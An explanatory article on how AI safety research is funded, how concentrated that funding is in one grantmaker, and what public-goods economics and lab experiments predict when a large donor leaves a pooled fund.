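# Funding shortfalls and donor exit in pooled funds for AI safety research

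## What is a pooled fund, and who pays for AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes studying how models work internally and testing whether they could help someone build a weapon. AI companies do some of this research in-house, and governments pay for some. Much of the independent work, at universities and nonprofit research groups, depends on grants from a small number of philanthropists. Some of them choose the grants themselves, while others give to a pooled fund, in which one body makes grants from several donors' money.

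Pooling spares each donor the work of finding and vetting projects, and a grantee can write one application instead of the ten it might otherwise have written. But every grantee also comes to depend on the fund's largest donor. Climate finance and global health have relied on pooled funds for much longer than AI safety has, so most of the evidence about what happens when a large donor leaves comes from those fields.

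### The basic terms

Suppose twenty households on a private lane agree to pay for street lamps. They put money into one account, and a committee of three residents hires the electrician. The account is a pooled fund. One family pays far more than anyone else, which makes it the anchor donor, the donor that supplies the largest share of a fund's money.

Every three years the committee holds a meeting to raise money for the next three. International funds call such a round a replenishment and usually hold one every three to five years. At the meeting, donors publicly promise to pay certain sums, and these promises are called pledges. Whether a pledge is legally binding depends on what the donor signed.

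A shortfall is the gap between the money received and a stated benchmark, so its size depends on which benchmark is used. Suppose the committee wanted $10,000, the households pledged $8,000 and only $7,000 arrived, and the previous round's budget was $7,500. The fund is $3,000 short of its target, $1,000 short of its pledges and $500 short of its previous budget.

Suppose the big house had supplied $3,000 of that $7,000, and its owners decide to stop. This is a donor exit, meaning a donor's decision to stop or sharply cut its payments, whether announced, gradual or sudden. The committee has time to find money elsewhere if the owners warn it a year ahead, but not if they quietly cancel their bank transfer. Either way, the other nineteen households are left with a $4,000 fund, and each has to decide whether to pay more.

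Their decision is awkward because the lamps light the lane for everyone, including people who paid nothing, and one person's use of the light leaves just as much for others. Something with those two properties is a public good. A household that notices this may give less because its neighbours' gifts already keep the lamps on, which economists call free-riding.

### Why safety research is partly a public good

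A good is public if providers can't keep non-payers out and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A satellite network meets only the second condition, because it can shut out non-subscribers but one more subscriber takes nothing from the rest. Fish in the open ocean meet only the first, because nobody can keep others from fishing there but each fish can be caught only once. A stable climate meets both. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the knowledge produced by safety research does too.

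When a research group publishes a better method for detecting dangerous abilities in a model, every developer can use it the next day, including competitors that contributed nothing. Regulators can use it too, and the public gets safer products without paying. Whoever funded the work bears the whole cost and has no way to charge the others. Blomquist and colleagues point out that companies and countries acting on this incentive will spend less on safety than would be best for them jointly. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest grantmaker in the field, adds that a company collects the rewards of a more capable model quickly, while the risks are distant and fall mostly on other people.

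Safety research is only partly a public good, because only its published results are available to everyone, like the light from a street lamp. The money, computing power and specialist staff that go into the research are private goods, and a researcher who works for one laboratory is unavailable to others. A company can keep a result to itself, at least for a while. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives firms and governments a reason not to share them.

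### Who pays, and how much

Philanthropists spend much less on AI safety than on older causes. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated philanthropic spending on climate risk at about $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly twenty times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. AI safety funding has grown very fast since. The most complete current tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a small grantmaking platform and appears in its own list. The totals and shares at the foot of the table are sums over its rows.

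| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose money, and who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Multi-donor funds with one dominant donor |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Foundation spending its own money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly advice to donors, plus some pooled funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Foundation, not seeking donations |
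| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pooled fund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | One donor in 2025, two in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Platform |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Pooled fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | One couple's foundation |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Training charity that passes on money it raises |
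| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | One main donor |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Pooled fund |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1.85B** | |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72%** | **54%** | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By its own count, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

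If Coefficient had given nothing in 2025, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to keep the total the same. For 2026 the multiple is 2.2. Funding therefore looks less concentrated than it was, but nearly all of the change comes from five funders for which Manifund has a zero or a blank for 2025. The most important is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose means depend on OpenAI's value because it owns a large stake in the company. Among the eight funders with a 2025 figure above zero, Coefficient's share falls only from 72% to 70%.

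The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is one of the least certain figures in the table. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and Manifund extrapolated the $250 million from that. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Without the foundation's row, Coefficient's 2026 share goes back up to 62%. Longview's $200 million is based on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers other causes, including animal welfare.

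Coefficient's row has problems too. Manifund got its 2025 figure of $409 million by adding up two public grant lists. Using Coefficient's narrower figure of $351 million lowers its share that year to 69%. The 2026 figure is far higher than the roughly $287 million that Manifund most recently counted on the same two lists, partly because the lists omit some very large grants, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Many of the big grants also run for several years, so some of the money Coefficient commits in 2026 will not be available to spend that year. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, will receive its grant of more than $70 million over two years.

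Some dollars appear twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends part of its money through Manifund. Manifund thinks this double counting does not change the overall picture, and removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund from the 2026 column supports that view, since Coefficient's share rises only to 56%.

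The table's omissions are probably the larger distortion. It has no row for AI companies' in-house research or for government programmes. Its totals also leave out the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million with AI companies among its donors, and the Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute. The shares above describe philanthropic grantmaking for AI safety and are a poor guide to total spending on it.

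### Who controls the money

Many of these names include the word "fund", but they refer to quite different arrangements. The difference matters for donor exit because donors give up control of money they pay into a pool, while donors on a platform keep control of theirs.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is a true pool. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly, and it has raised more than $30 million from several donors. Astralis, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, runs another pool, Shared Horizons. It reports well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, is smaller. Other pools are too small to appear in Manifund's table. One of these, the Global Catastrophic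 Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, directed just over $1 million to frontier AI risks in six months, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

In November 2025 Coefficient turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. These are formally pooled funds, but they have an unusually large anchor donor, Good Ventures. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and donors other than Good Ventures supplied just over $200 million of it, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The remaining money, roughly four-fifths of the total, came from one couple.

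At the other end, some foundations have a single source of money. Schmidt Sciences spends the money of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The GTR AI Safety Fund depends on €50 million that the German investor Jan Beckers has promised over three to seven years, though it invites others to join. When a fund has only one donor, that donor cannot free-ride on others, and the fund ends if the donor leaves.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder to classify because, despite its name, it has no shared pool of money. Recommenders score the applications, software simulates the results of different ways to divide the money, and in 2024 the funder could adjust the final amounts, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names a single funder, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him and funded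 $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended in the main round.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, opens a similar process to anyone with enough money to give. According to Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, funders can join or leave whenever they like and commit nothing in advance. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes how they can follow evaluators they trust or pick projects directly, and share the cost with others who want the same project. Tallinn's opening offer was a conditional pledge of $10 million, which would take effect only if other funders put in $10 million too. A donor can leave such a platform unannounced by sitting out the next round, and grantees find out when that round is smaller.

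### Does the field depend too much on one funder?

Coefficient itself thinks it supplies too large a share of the field's money. When one funder dominates, research it overlooks tends to go underfunded, and Coefficient has given an example from its own record. It was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and by 2025 it was trying to catch up. In the meantime, the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work.

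Grantees have a more immediate worry, because one programme officer's decision can determine whether their organisation survives. They then start to plan around what that officer will like, even if the funder never leaves. Policy groups also gain credibility from donors who share their region or politics, such as European donors for a European group or conservative donors for a conservative one, so Good Ventures' money cannot fully replace those donations.

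Many grantees therefore try to keep any single source below half of their budget. Coefficient points out that this creates an unofficial match, in which each dollar from someone else lets the grantee accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. If a group that strictly follows this rule loses $1 million from a small donor, it must also turn down $1 million from Coefficient, so it can lose twice what the donor gave.

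Alternatives to Coefficient now exist. Coefficient names Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as independent of it, and Astralis hopes to move around $100 million in 2026. Some grantees already draw on several sources. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from backers that included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. There is also a case against splitting the money among too many funders, because a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer and each additional independent funder raises the chance that it finds one. This objection has some force against hundreds of small funders, but much less against five or six large ones that share information.

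Other funders exist, but several depend partly on Moskovitz or Coefficient. Moskovitz supplied almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient gave Longview early operating support and is a major backer of BlueDot. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, several of the funders listed below Coefficient would shrink too.

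New donors cannot always step in quickly, either. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient grantmaker, acknowledged that money from other sources was scarcer than Coefficient's own. It also described millions of dollars going unspent for another year because too few people were qualified to investigate grants. The largest grantees may be too big for other funders to support. Besides Coefficient, Manifund's table shows only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview with more for the whole field in 2026 than the $160 million that Coefficient approved for Resolution alone.

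## Why do donors to a shared fund give less than they jointly want?

When a fund pays for a public good, a donor who counts only its own benefit stops giving even though another dollar would still be worth more than a dollar to the group. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, economists worked out how far this leaves total giving below what the donors jointly want, and an example with three donors covers most of their reasoning.

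### How much the donors jointly want

Suppose three donors each have $10 million to split between a gift to the fund, g, and other spending, x. The fund, G, is the sum of the three gifts. Each donor's satisfaction is √(x × G), so it gives equal weight to other spending and the fund, and gets no satisfaction if either is zero.

A donor's utility here is x × G, where x is private spending and G is the size of the fund. An extra dollar in the fund raises utility by x, and a dollar less of private spending lowers it by G. The donor would therefore give up about x/G dollars of private spending for one more dollar in the fund. For a donor with 8 in private spending and a fund of 4, that is about two dollars.

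In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the right amount of a public good. Only one person eats a given loaf of bread, so each buyer can compare its price with its value to them. But all the donors benefit from each dollar in a shared fund, so the fund is the right size when the values they place on one more dollar add up to exactly one dollar. Samuelson usually gets the credit for bringing this theory into modern economics, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill and others.

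In the example, the condition is x₁/G + x₂/G + x₃/G = 1, which means the donors' private spending must add up to G. They have 30 in total, so 15 should go to the fund and 15 to private spending. If they share the cost equally, each gives 5 and has a satisfaction of √(5 × 15), or about 8.66.

### What they give when each decides alone

When each donor chooses its own gift, taking the other two as fixed, it keeps giving as long as another dollar in the fund is worth more to it than another dollar of private spending. It stops when x/G falls to 1, where its private spending equals the fund. The total of 30 then splits into four equal parts, the private spending of the three donors and the fund, so G is 7.5. Each donor gives 2.5, keeps 7.5 and has a satisfaction of 7.5.

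The fund gets only half of what the donors jointly want. One more dollar would be worth a dollar to each of the three donors, or three dollars in total, but no donor will give a dollar to get only a dollar's worth in return.

The donors could agree to give 5 each, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. A donor who gives nothing while the others pay their 5 keeps 10 and still benefits from a fund of 10, so its satisfaction rises from 8.66 to 10. The other two donors' satisfaction drops to 7.07, which is lower than if nobody had made an agreement.

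Suppose one donor leaves and takes its 10 with it. The other two have 20, which now splits into three equal parts, so the fund is 6.67 and each donor gives 3.33. Their extra giving replaces 1.67 of the 2.5 that the third donor gave, or two thirds. They had been giving less because of the third donor's money.

The same method works for any number of donors. If n donors remain and all of them give, their money plus any outside gift splits into n + 1 equal parts, one of which goes to the fund. Gaining or losing an outside dollar changes the fund by 1/(n + 1) dollars. The replacement rate is n/(n + 1), which is 67% with two donors left and 91% with ten.

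Larger groups replace a lost donor's contribution more fully because each member was already free-riding more. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of the best supply of a collective good. Ten donors holding 10 each produce a fund of 9.1 when the efficient size is 50, and a hundred produce 9.9 when it is 500. As more donors join, the fund grows but never reaches 10, while the amount the group jointly wants keeps growing.

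### When it doesn't matter who has the money

Suppose one of the three donors gets richer at the others' expense, so that the three hold 12, 9 and 9. Their total is still 30, and as long as all three give, it still splits into four parts of 7.5, one for the fund and one for each donor's private spending. The richer donor gives 4.5 and the others give 1.5 each. Each donor's gift has changed by exactly as much as its wealth, so nobody is better or worse off.

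*The Private Provision of a Public Good* (Warr, 1983) proved this result, known as neutrality, for donors with any mix of tastes. As in the example, each donor's private spending depends only on prices and the size of the fund. Adding up all the budgets therefore gives one equation that depends on the donors' total money but not on how it is divided among them, and that equation determines the size of the fund.

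The proof requires that everyone whose wealth changes is already giving, that nobody loses more than they were giving, and that people pay voluntarily for only one public good. Warr notes that the result does not extend directly to two or more public goods, and most large AI safety donors also support other causes. When such a donor replaces lost AI safety money, some of the replacement may come from the donor's biosecurity or animal welfare grants.

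*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extends the analysis to larger transfers, which can change who gives and therefore the size of the fund. It also examines how far government spending on a public good crowds out private gifts. If a government taxes each of the three donors 1 and pays the 3 into the fund, each donor cuts its gift from 2.5 to 1.5 and the fund stays at 7.5.

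The effect of a donor's exit depends on where its money goes afterwards. If the government stops paying and returns the tax, the donors replace all 3. If it stops paying but spends the tax on something else, the donors have 27 between them and replace only three quarters of the loss, so the fund drops to 6.75. Donors fully replace the loss only when the departing donor's money goes to people who will give it to the same cause.

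These results also assume that donors know how much money the others have. Barbieri and Malueg studied donors who know only their own incomes, and found that neutrality can fail and that crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. The model is therefore less reliable for unannounced exits, where the remaining donors have to guess how large the gap is.

### One rich donor and two small ones

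If the richest donor holds 15 and the others 7.5 each, the small donors have just stopped giving and the rich one supplies the whole fund of 7.5. Beyond that point, moving more money to the rich donor makes the fund bigger. If the rich donor has 20 and the others have 5 each, it gives 10 and keeps 10, because it gives until its private spending equals the fund. A small donor then values another dollar in the fund at 5/10, or 50 cents, so it gives nothing.

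If the large donor leaves, the small donors' 10 splits into three equal parts, so the fund falls from 10 to 3.33 and the replacement rate is one third. The table repeats the calculation for different splits of the same total of 30. The efficient fund before anyone leaves is 15 in every row.

| Money held by the three donors | Fund | Fund after the largest leaves | Fall | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
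| 10, 10, 10 | 7.5 | 6.67 | 11% | 67% |
| 15, 7.5, 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 20, 5, 5 | 10 | 3.33 | 67% | 33% |
| 25, 2.5, 2.5 | 12.5 | 1.67 | 87% | 13% |

The top two rows have the same budget, but the second fund loses three times as much when its largest donor leaves, so a fund's size doesn't show how exposed it is to that loss. The bottom two funds are larger and closer to the efficient 15, because a rich donor benefits enough to pay for much of the work itself. They are also much more fragile, because the remaining donors have less money and had been giving nothing.

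A partial cut can be worse in one respect, which is that nobody may replace any of the loss. If the large donor in the third row halves its gift from 10 to 5, a dollar in the fund becomes worth exactly a dollar to each small donor. That is still not enough to make them give, so the fund falls to 5.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used this logic to explain why large countries seemed to pay too much for shared defence. In their simplest case, Big Atlantis buys all the defence it wants, which is more than Little Atlantis would buy on its own, so Little Atlantis buys none. The split is less extreme but still lopsided when the model accounts for defence spending leaving Big Atlantis with less money for other things. Among the donors with 12, 9 and 9, the richest has a third more money than each of the others and gives three times as much.

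They tested the idea on 1964 data from 14 of NATO's 15 members (all but Iceland). Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. But with only 14 countries, the result is sensitive to which ones are included. The correlation drops to 0.19 without the United States and Luxembourg, and rises to 0.73 without Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest spending share.

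Portugal was also using its army to fight an independence movement in Angola, a purpose unrelated to NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that such private benefits give members a reason to spend more, which shrinks the shortfall. A company that can use safety research in its own products has a similar reason to spend more on it.

### Would an anchor donor leave to make the others pay?

Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large member's threat to stop contributing would rarely be believable, because it values the shared good most and so has the most to lose. The example supports this view. If the donor with 20 stops giving but still cares about the work, it keeps all 20 and the small donors raise the fund to 3.33, but its satisfaction falls from 10 to 8.16.

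One of three equal donors gains by leaving the fund. It keeps its 10, the other two give 6.67 between them, and its satisfaction rises from 7.5 to 8.16. But it has to convince the others that it won't come back, since otherwise they may wait for it. So a mid-sized donor may well leave to shift the cost onto others, while an anchor donor that leaves has more likely lost money or changed its priorities.

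Concentration also makes it harder to agree on a fix. One natural rule, called a Lindahl scheme, charges each donor in proportion to how much that donor values the last dollar in the fund. It charges three equal donors 5 each, and all of them gain. When the donors hold 20, 5 and 5, it charges them 10, 2.5 and 2.5. The fund reaches 15, but each small donor's satisfaction falls from 7.07 to 6.12, because that donor previously gave nothing and still benefited from a fund of 10.

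Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) found that everyone gains from such a scheme when incomes are not too unequal or when the group is large. In the unequal example, a deal could still work if the large donor paid 12.5 and the small ones 1.25 each, but the large donor would then be supplying 83% of the fund.

### Donors who value the act of giving

In the example, a donor gives only if it has more money than the whole fund. With many donors of unequal wealth, the fund grows so large that only the richest give. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows, and argued that a model with this result does not fit even the broadest facts about charity.

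AI safety funding doesn't fit the model either. In Manifund's tally for 2025, the Transformative AI Fund gave less than 1% of what Coefficient gave. Donors who cared only about the total would have had little reason to add such a small amount. Some probably believe that smaller funds find grants Coefficient misses, in which case they are paying for something different from what Coefficient funds. Others may simply want to contribute.

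Economists call the satisfaction people get from their own gift warm glow. It works like a private good because only the giver enjoys it. Pure altruists, who feel no warm glow, treat other people's gifts as perfect substitutes for their own. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) test these two motives in *Why Do People Give?*. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, modelled donors who have both motives and found that other people's gifts only partly crowd out their own.

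Suppose each donor has 10 to divide between private spending, x, and a gift to the fund, g. To include warm glow, let its satisfaction be the cube root of x × G × g, where G is the fund's total, so that it values its own gift as much as its private spending or the fund. Moving a dollar from private spending to the fund shrinks x by a fraction 1/x and raises G and g by fractions 1/G and 1/g. The donor stops giving more when the loss equals the combined gains, or 1/x = 1/G + 1/g. With three equal donors, G is 3g, so each gives 5.71 and the fund is 17.1. If one leaves, G is 2g, so the other two each give 6 and the fund falls to 12.

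The two remaining donors raise their gifts by only 0.29 each, and the replacement rate drops from 67% to 10%. They were already giving for their own reasons, so the third donor's exit changes little for them. Even a weak warm glow lowers the replacement rate, which is 48% if a donor's own gift counts for a tenth as much as the other two things the donor values.

With the unequal donors, warm glow keeps the small ones giving about 2.7 each while the large one gives 12.6. Although three donors now support the fund instead of one, it again falls by about two thirds when the large donor leaves, from 17.9 to 6, and the small donors replace only 5% of the lost gift. Small donors who keep giving alongside an anchor donor may be loyal to the fund without being willing to fill a gap.

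### Projects that need a minimum sum

The example so far assumes that every dollar buys some research, but some projects are worthless below a certain size, such as a laboratory that needs a core team and a computing cluster. Suppose the fund is useless unless it reaches 12. If three equal donors each expect the others to give 4, each will give 4, because giving less would waste everyone's money. The minimum raises their total from 7.5 to 12.

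When one donor leaves, the result depends on what the remaining two expect of each other. If each trusts the other to give 6, both do so and replace the whole loss. If either expects the other to give nothing, it has no reason to give, because its own 10 can't reach the required 12, so the fund collapses. A promise to return the gifts if the total falls short makes full replacement easier to achieve, because a donor then risks little by going first.

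When donors have unequal budgets, those who remain may be unable to continue a project after one leaves. If a project needs 12 and one of three donors has 20, that donor can fund it alone. But if that donor leaves, the other two have only 10 between them, and the project ends however much they trust each other.

### Giving spread over time

Real donors pay in instalments, and they can wait to see what the others do. In Anat Admati and Motty Perry's 1991 model of this problem, two partners take turns paying towards a project that is worth nothing until it is finished. Neither can get its money back, and the project may never be finished even when it is worth more to the partners together than it costs.

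Suppose the finished project is worth 10 to each of two donors, and each round of delay cuts that value by a tenth. A donor who could make the last payment now can instead wait one round for the other to make it, and get 9. The donor will therefore pay at most 1 to finish now.

Suppose two donors take turns paying instalments on a project that will be worth 10 to each of them, and each discounts payoffs by 10% per round of delay. A donor will pay at most 1 for the last instalment, because if it waits a round for the other donor to pay, it still gets a project worth 9. A donor who pays the second-to-last instalment gets the finished project one round later, worth 9. If it waits, the other donor pays that instalment and it pays the last one two rounds from now. That is worth 7.29 (10 minus the payment of 1, discounted twice), so it will pay at most 1.71. The instalment before that can be at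 most 1.39, and earlier ones keep shrinking. However many rounds there are, the instalments never add up to more than 10, so a project that costs 12 doesn't start, although it is worth 20 to the two donors together.

The timing of an exit therefore matters. Suppose a third donor leaves after paying 5 towards the project. The other two will fund the remaining 7, though in seven instalments because each waits for the other to pay. If the third donor leaves before paying anything, the full 12 remains and the other two give nothing.

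Admati and Perry also found that donors reach the efficient outcome if they make promises and owe money only once those promises cover the whole cost. Each can promise 6, knowing that it will lose nothing if the other doesn't. Jaan Tallinn's conditional pledge to Lightcone Commons used a similar idea.

Spreading payments out can also help donors cooperate. In 2000 Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews studied donors who can give any amount in each period and see the running total. A donor can then pay a little at a time and stop if the total hasn't grown as expected. Marx and Matthews showed that under some conditions the threat of stopping is enough to get a project almost completely funded, even when donors would not fund it in a single round.

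The same kind of threat can keep three equal donors giving 5 each every year. A donor that skips a payment gets a satisfaction of 10 that year instead of 8.66, but if the others respond by going back to giving whatever suits them alone, it gets 7.5 in every later year. Skipping leaves the donor worse off overall as long as it values next year's satisfaction at more than about 54% of this year's.

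A fund that works this way has more to lose when a donor leaves. If the two remaining donors trust each other enough to keep giving 5 each, the fund falls from 15 to 10. They don't make up the difference, because they were already giving as much as they jointly want to. If the exit breaks their trust, each goes back to giving 3.33 and the fund falls to 6.67, a loss of 8.33, although the donor who left gave only 5.

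## What do experiments show about how people contribute to a shared fund?

How donors react when someone else stops giving depends on their motives, such as enjoyment of giving itself. Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have studied these motives by giving volunteers money and letting them divide it between themselves and a common pot.

### The standard game

In a typical version, four students who can't talk to one another each get 20 tokens, which they can later exchange for cash. Each privately decides how many tokens to put into a shared project. Player i then earns

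πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where y is the starting sum, gᵢ is the player's own contribution, n is the number of players and a is what each player earns from every token in the project. The experimenter sets a below 1, so that giving costs the giver money, but above 1/n, so that the group as a whole gains.

With four players (n = 4) and a return to each player of 0.4 tokens for every token given (a = 0.4), a token in the project earns 1.6 tokens for the group but only 0.4 for the person who gave it. Each player therefore earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Each earns 32 tokens if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

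Here a token put into the project earns 0.4 no matter how small the project is, whereas in the economists' model of donors, another dollar becomes more valuable as the fund shrinks. A selfish player in this game has no reason to replace a lost gift, so the game is better for studying how people respond to one another than how they respond to a funding gap.

### Why giving declines

In experiments where people play only once, they usually put 40% to 60% of their money into the shared fund, according to John Ledyard's survey *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (1995). This is more than selfish players would give but less than would produce the best result for the group.

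People tend to give less when they play repeatedly. Ledyard describes an experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas in which groups of four and ten played ten rounds. On average, contributions fell from 51% to 37% of tokens. They fell from 43% to 17% when each player earned 0.3 from each token put into the project, but only from 60% to 57% when each earned 0.75. Contributions did not decline in later experiments with groups of 40 and 100 at a return of 0.3, so the pattern is most reliable in small groups with low returns.

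Giving may fall over time because players learn that it doesn't pay. James Andreoni tested this in 1988 by comparing groups that stayed together for ten rounds with players who got new partners every round. If people give early on to encourage others to give later, the fixed groups should give more. They gave less, falling from 24 of their 50 tokens to 6, while the reshuffled players fell from 25 to 12. Andreoni also restarted the game, and giving recovered. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) point out in *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding* that players who had merely learned to free-ride would not have started giving again.

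### People who give if others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, offered a better explanation. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average gift by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20 tokens. The game was played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. One randomly chosen player in each group had to follow their table, so the answers could affect how much real money players earned.

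Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Most conditional cooperators also gave somewhat less than the average they were responding to. In a group of such people, contributions start at a moderate level and fall each round as members give slightly less than the previous round's average.

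When a donor leaves, conditional cooperators give less, whereas the donors in the economic model give more. Suppose one member of a group of four always gives 20 tokens, and each of the other three gives 80% of what the rest of the group gave on average in the previous round. The three settle at about 11.4 tokens each. If the large contributor then stops giving, the other three each give 6.1 tokens in the next round, 3.3 in the one after and 1.7 after that. The group's total eventually falls from about 54 tokens a round to zero, although the large contributor had supplied only 20 of them.

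If the three remaining donors ignore the missing contributor and compare themselves only with each other, their gifts fall more slowly, by a fifth each round. If they matched each other in full, their gifts would stay at 11.4. The size of the loss therefore depends on whom the remaining donors compare themselves with and how closely they match them. No donor replaces any of the missing money in these cases.

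### Punishing free riders

In the standard game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players punish individuals. After each round, the 112 participants could see what each group member had given and could pay to reduce any member's earnings. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

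A selfish player would never pay to reduce another player's earnings, particularly in groups that changed every round, where any better behaviour that followed would benefit strangers. Many players paid anyway. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average, enough to lose about two thirds of that round's earnings.

By the last round, groups that kept the same members were giving 18.2 of their 20 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without it. Groups that were reshuffled were giving 12.3 and 1.9. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, so the threat of punishment accounted for much of the effect.

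Members of a pooled fund can put some pressure on a donor that pays too little, for instance by criticising it or giving it less say over grants. They have much less influence over a donor that has left, because it no longer wants anything from the fund.

### Targets that the group must reach

A fixed target gives even selfish players a reason to make up a shortfall. Ledyard describes an experiment by Suleiman and Rapoport in which five players had 5 tokens each and the group earned a bonus only if their contributions reached a target.

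| Target, out of 25 tokens | Share of tokens given | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 85% |
| 15 | 66% | 80% |
| 20 | 73% | 39% |

Players gave more when the target was higher, but not enough to cover the increase. Losing a player has a similar effect to raising the target. If one of the five leaves and the target stays at 15, the other four have to give 75% of their tokens instead of 60%. High targets were even harder to reach when players started with unequal amounts. When the same researchers gave the five players between 3 and 7 tokens each, only 12% of groups reached the target of 20.

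People hold back partly because they fear wasting money and partly because they are tempted to let others pay. In another experiment in Ledyard's survey, each of seven people could keep $5 or give it up, and everyone received $10 if enough of them gave. When three givers were required, 51% gave, and a promise to return the money if the group failed raised this to 61%. When five were required, the promise made almost no difference (64% gave without it and 65% with it). But when the experimenters removed the extra $5 that non-givers kept after a success, 86% gave with a requirement of three and 93% with a requirement of five. A conditional pledge works like the refund, so it does not remove the temptation to let others pay.

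In the best-known target game, players contribute to avoid a loss. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds a player could give €0, €2 or €4, and the group needed €120 by the end, or €2 per player per round. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90%, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment.

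Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students and a 50% risk of loss, and made the players in some groups unequal. A computer chose the contributions in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. Every group, equal or unequal, had €36 in the pot when the players took over.

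Five of ten equal groups reached the target, against two of ten unequal ones. That gap is weak evidence on its own, since a gap at least as large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in six. The behaviour inside the groups is more informative. In successful groups, rich and poor players gave about €20 each in total, because the rich gave more in the later rounds. In failing groups, the rich gave €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Even in their first free choice, the rich gave more in groups that went on to succeed (€3.17) than in those that failed (€2.06).

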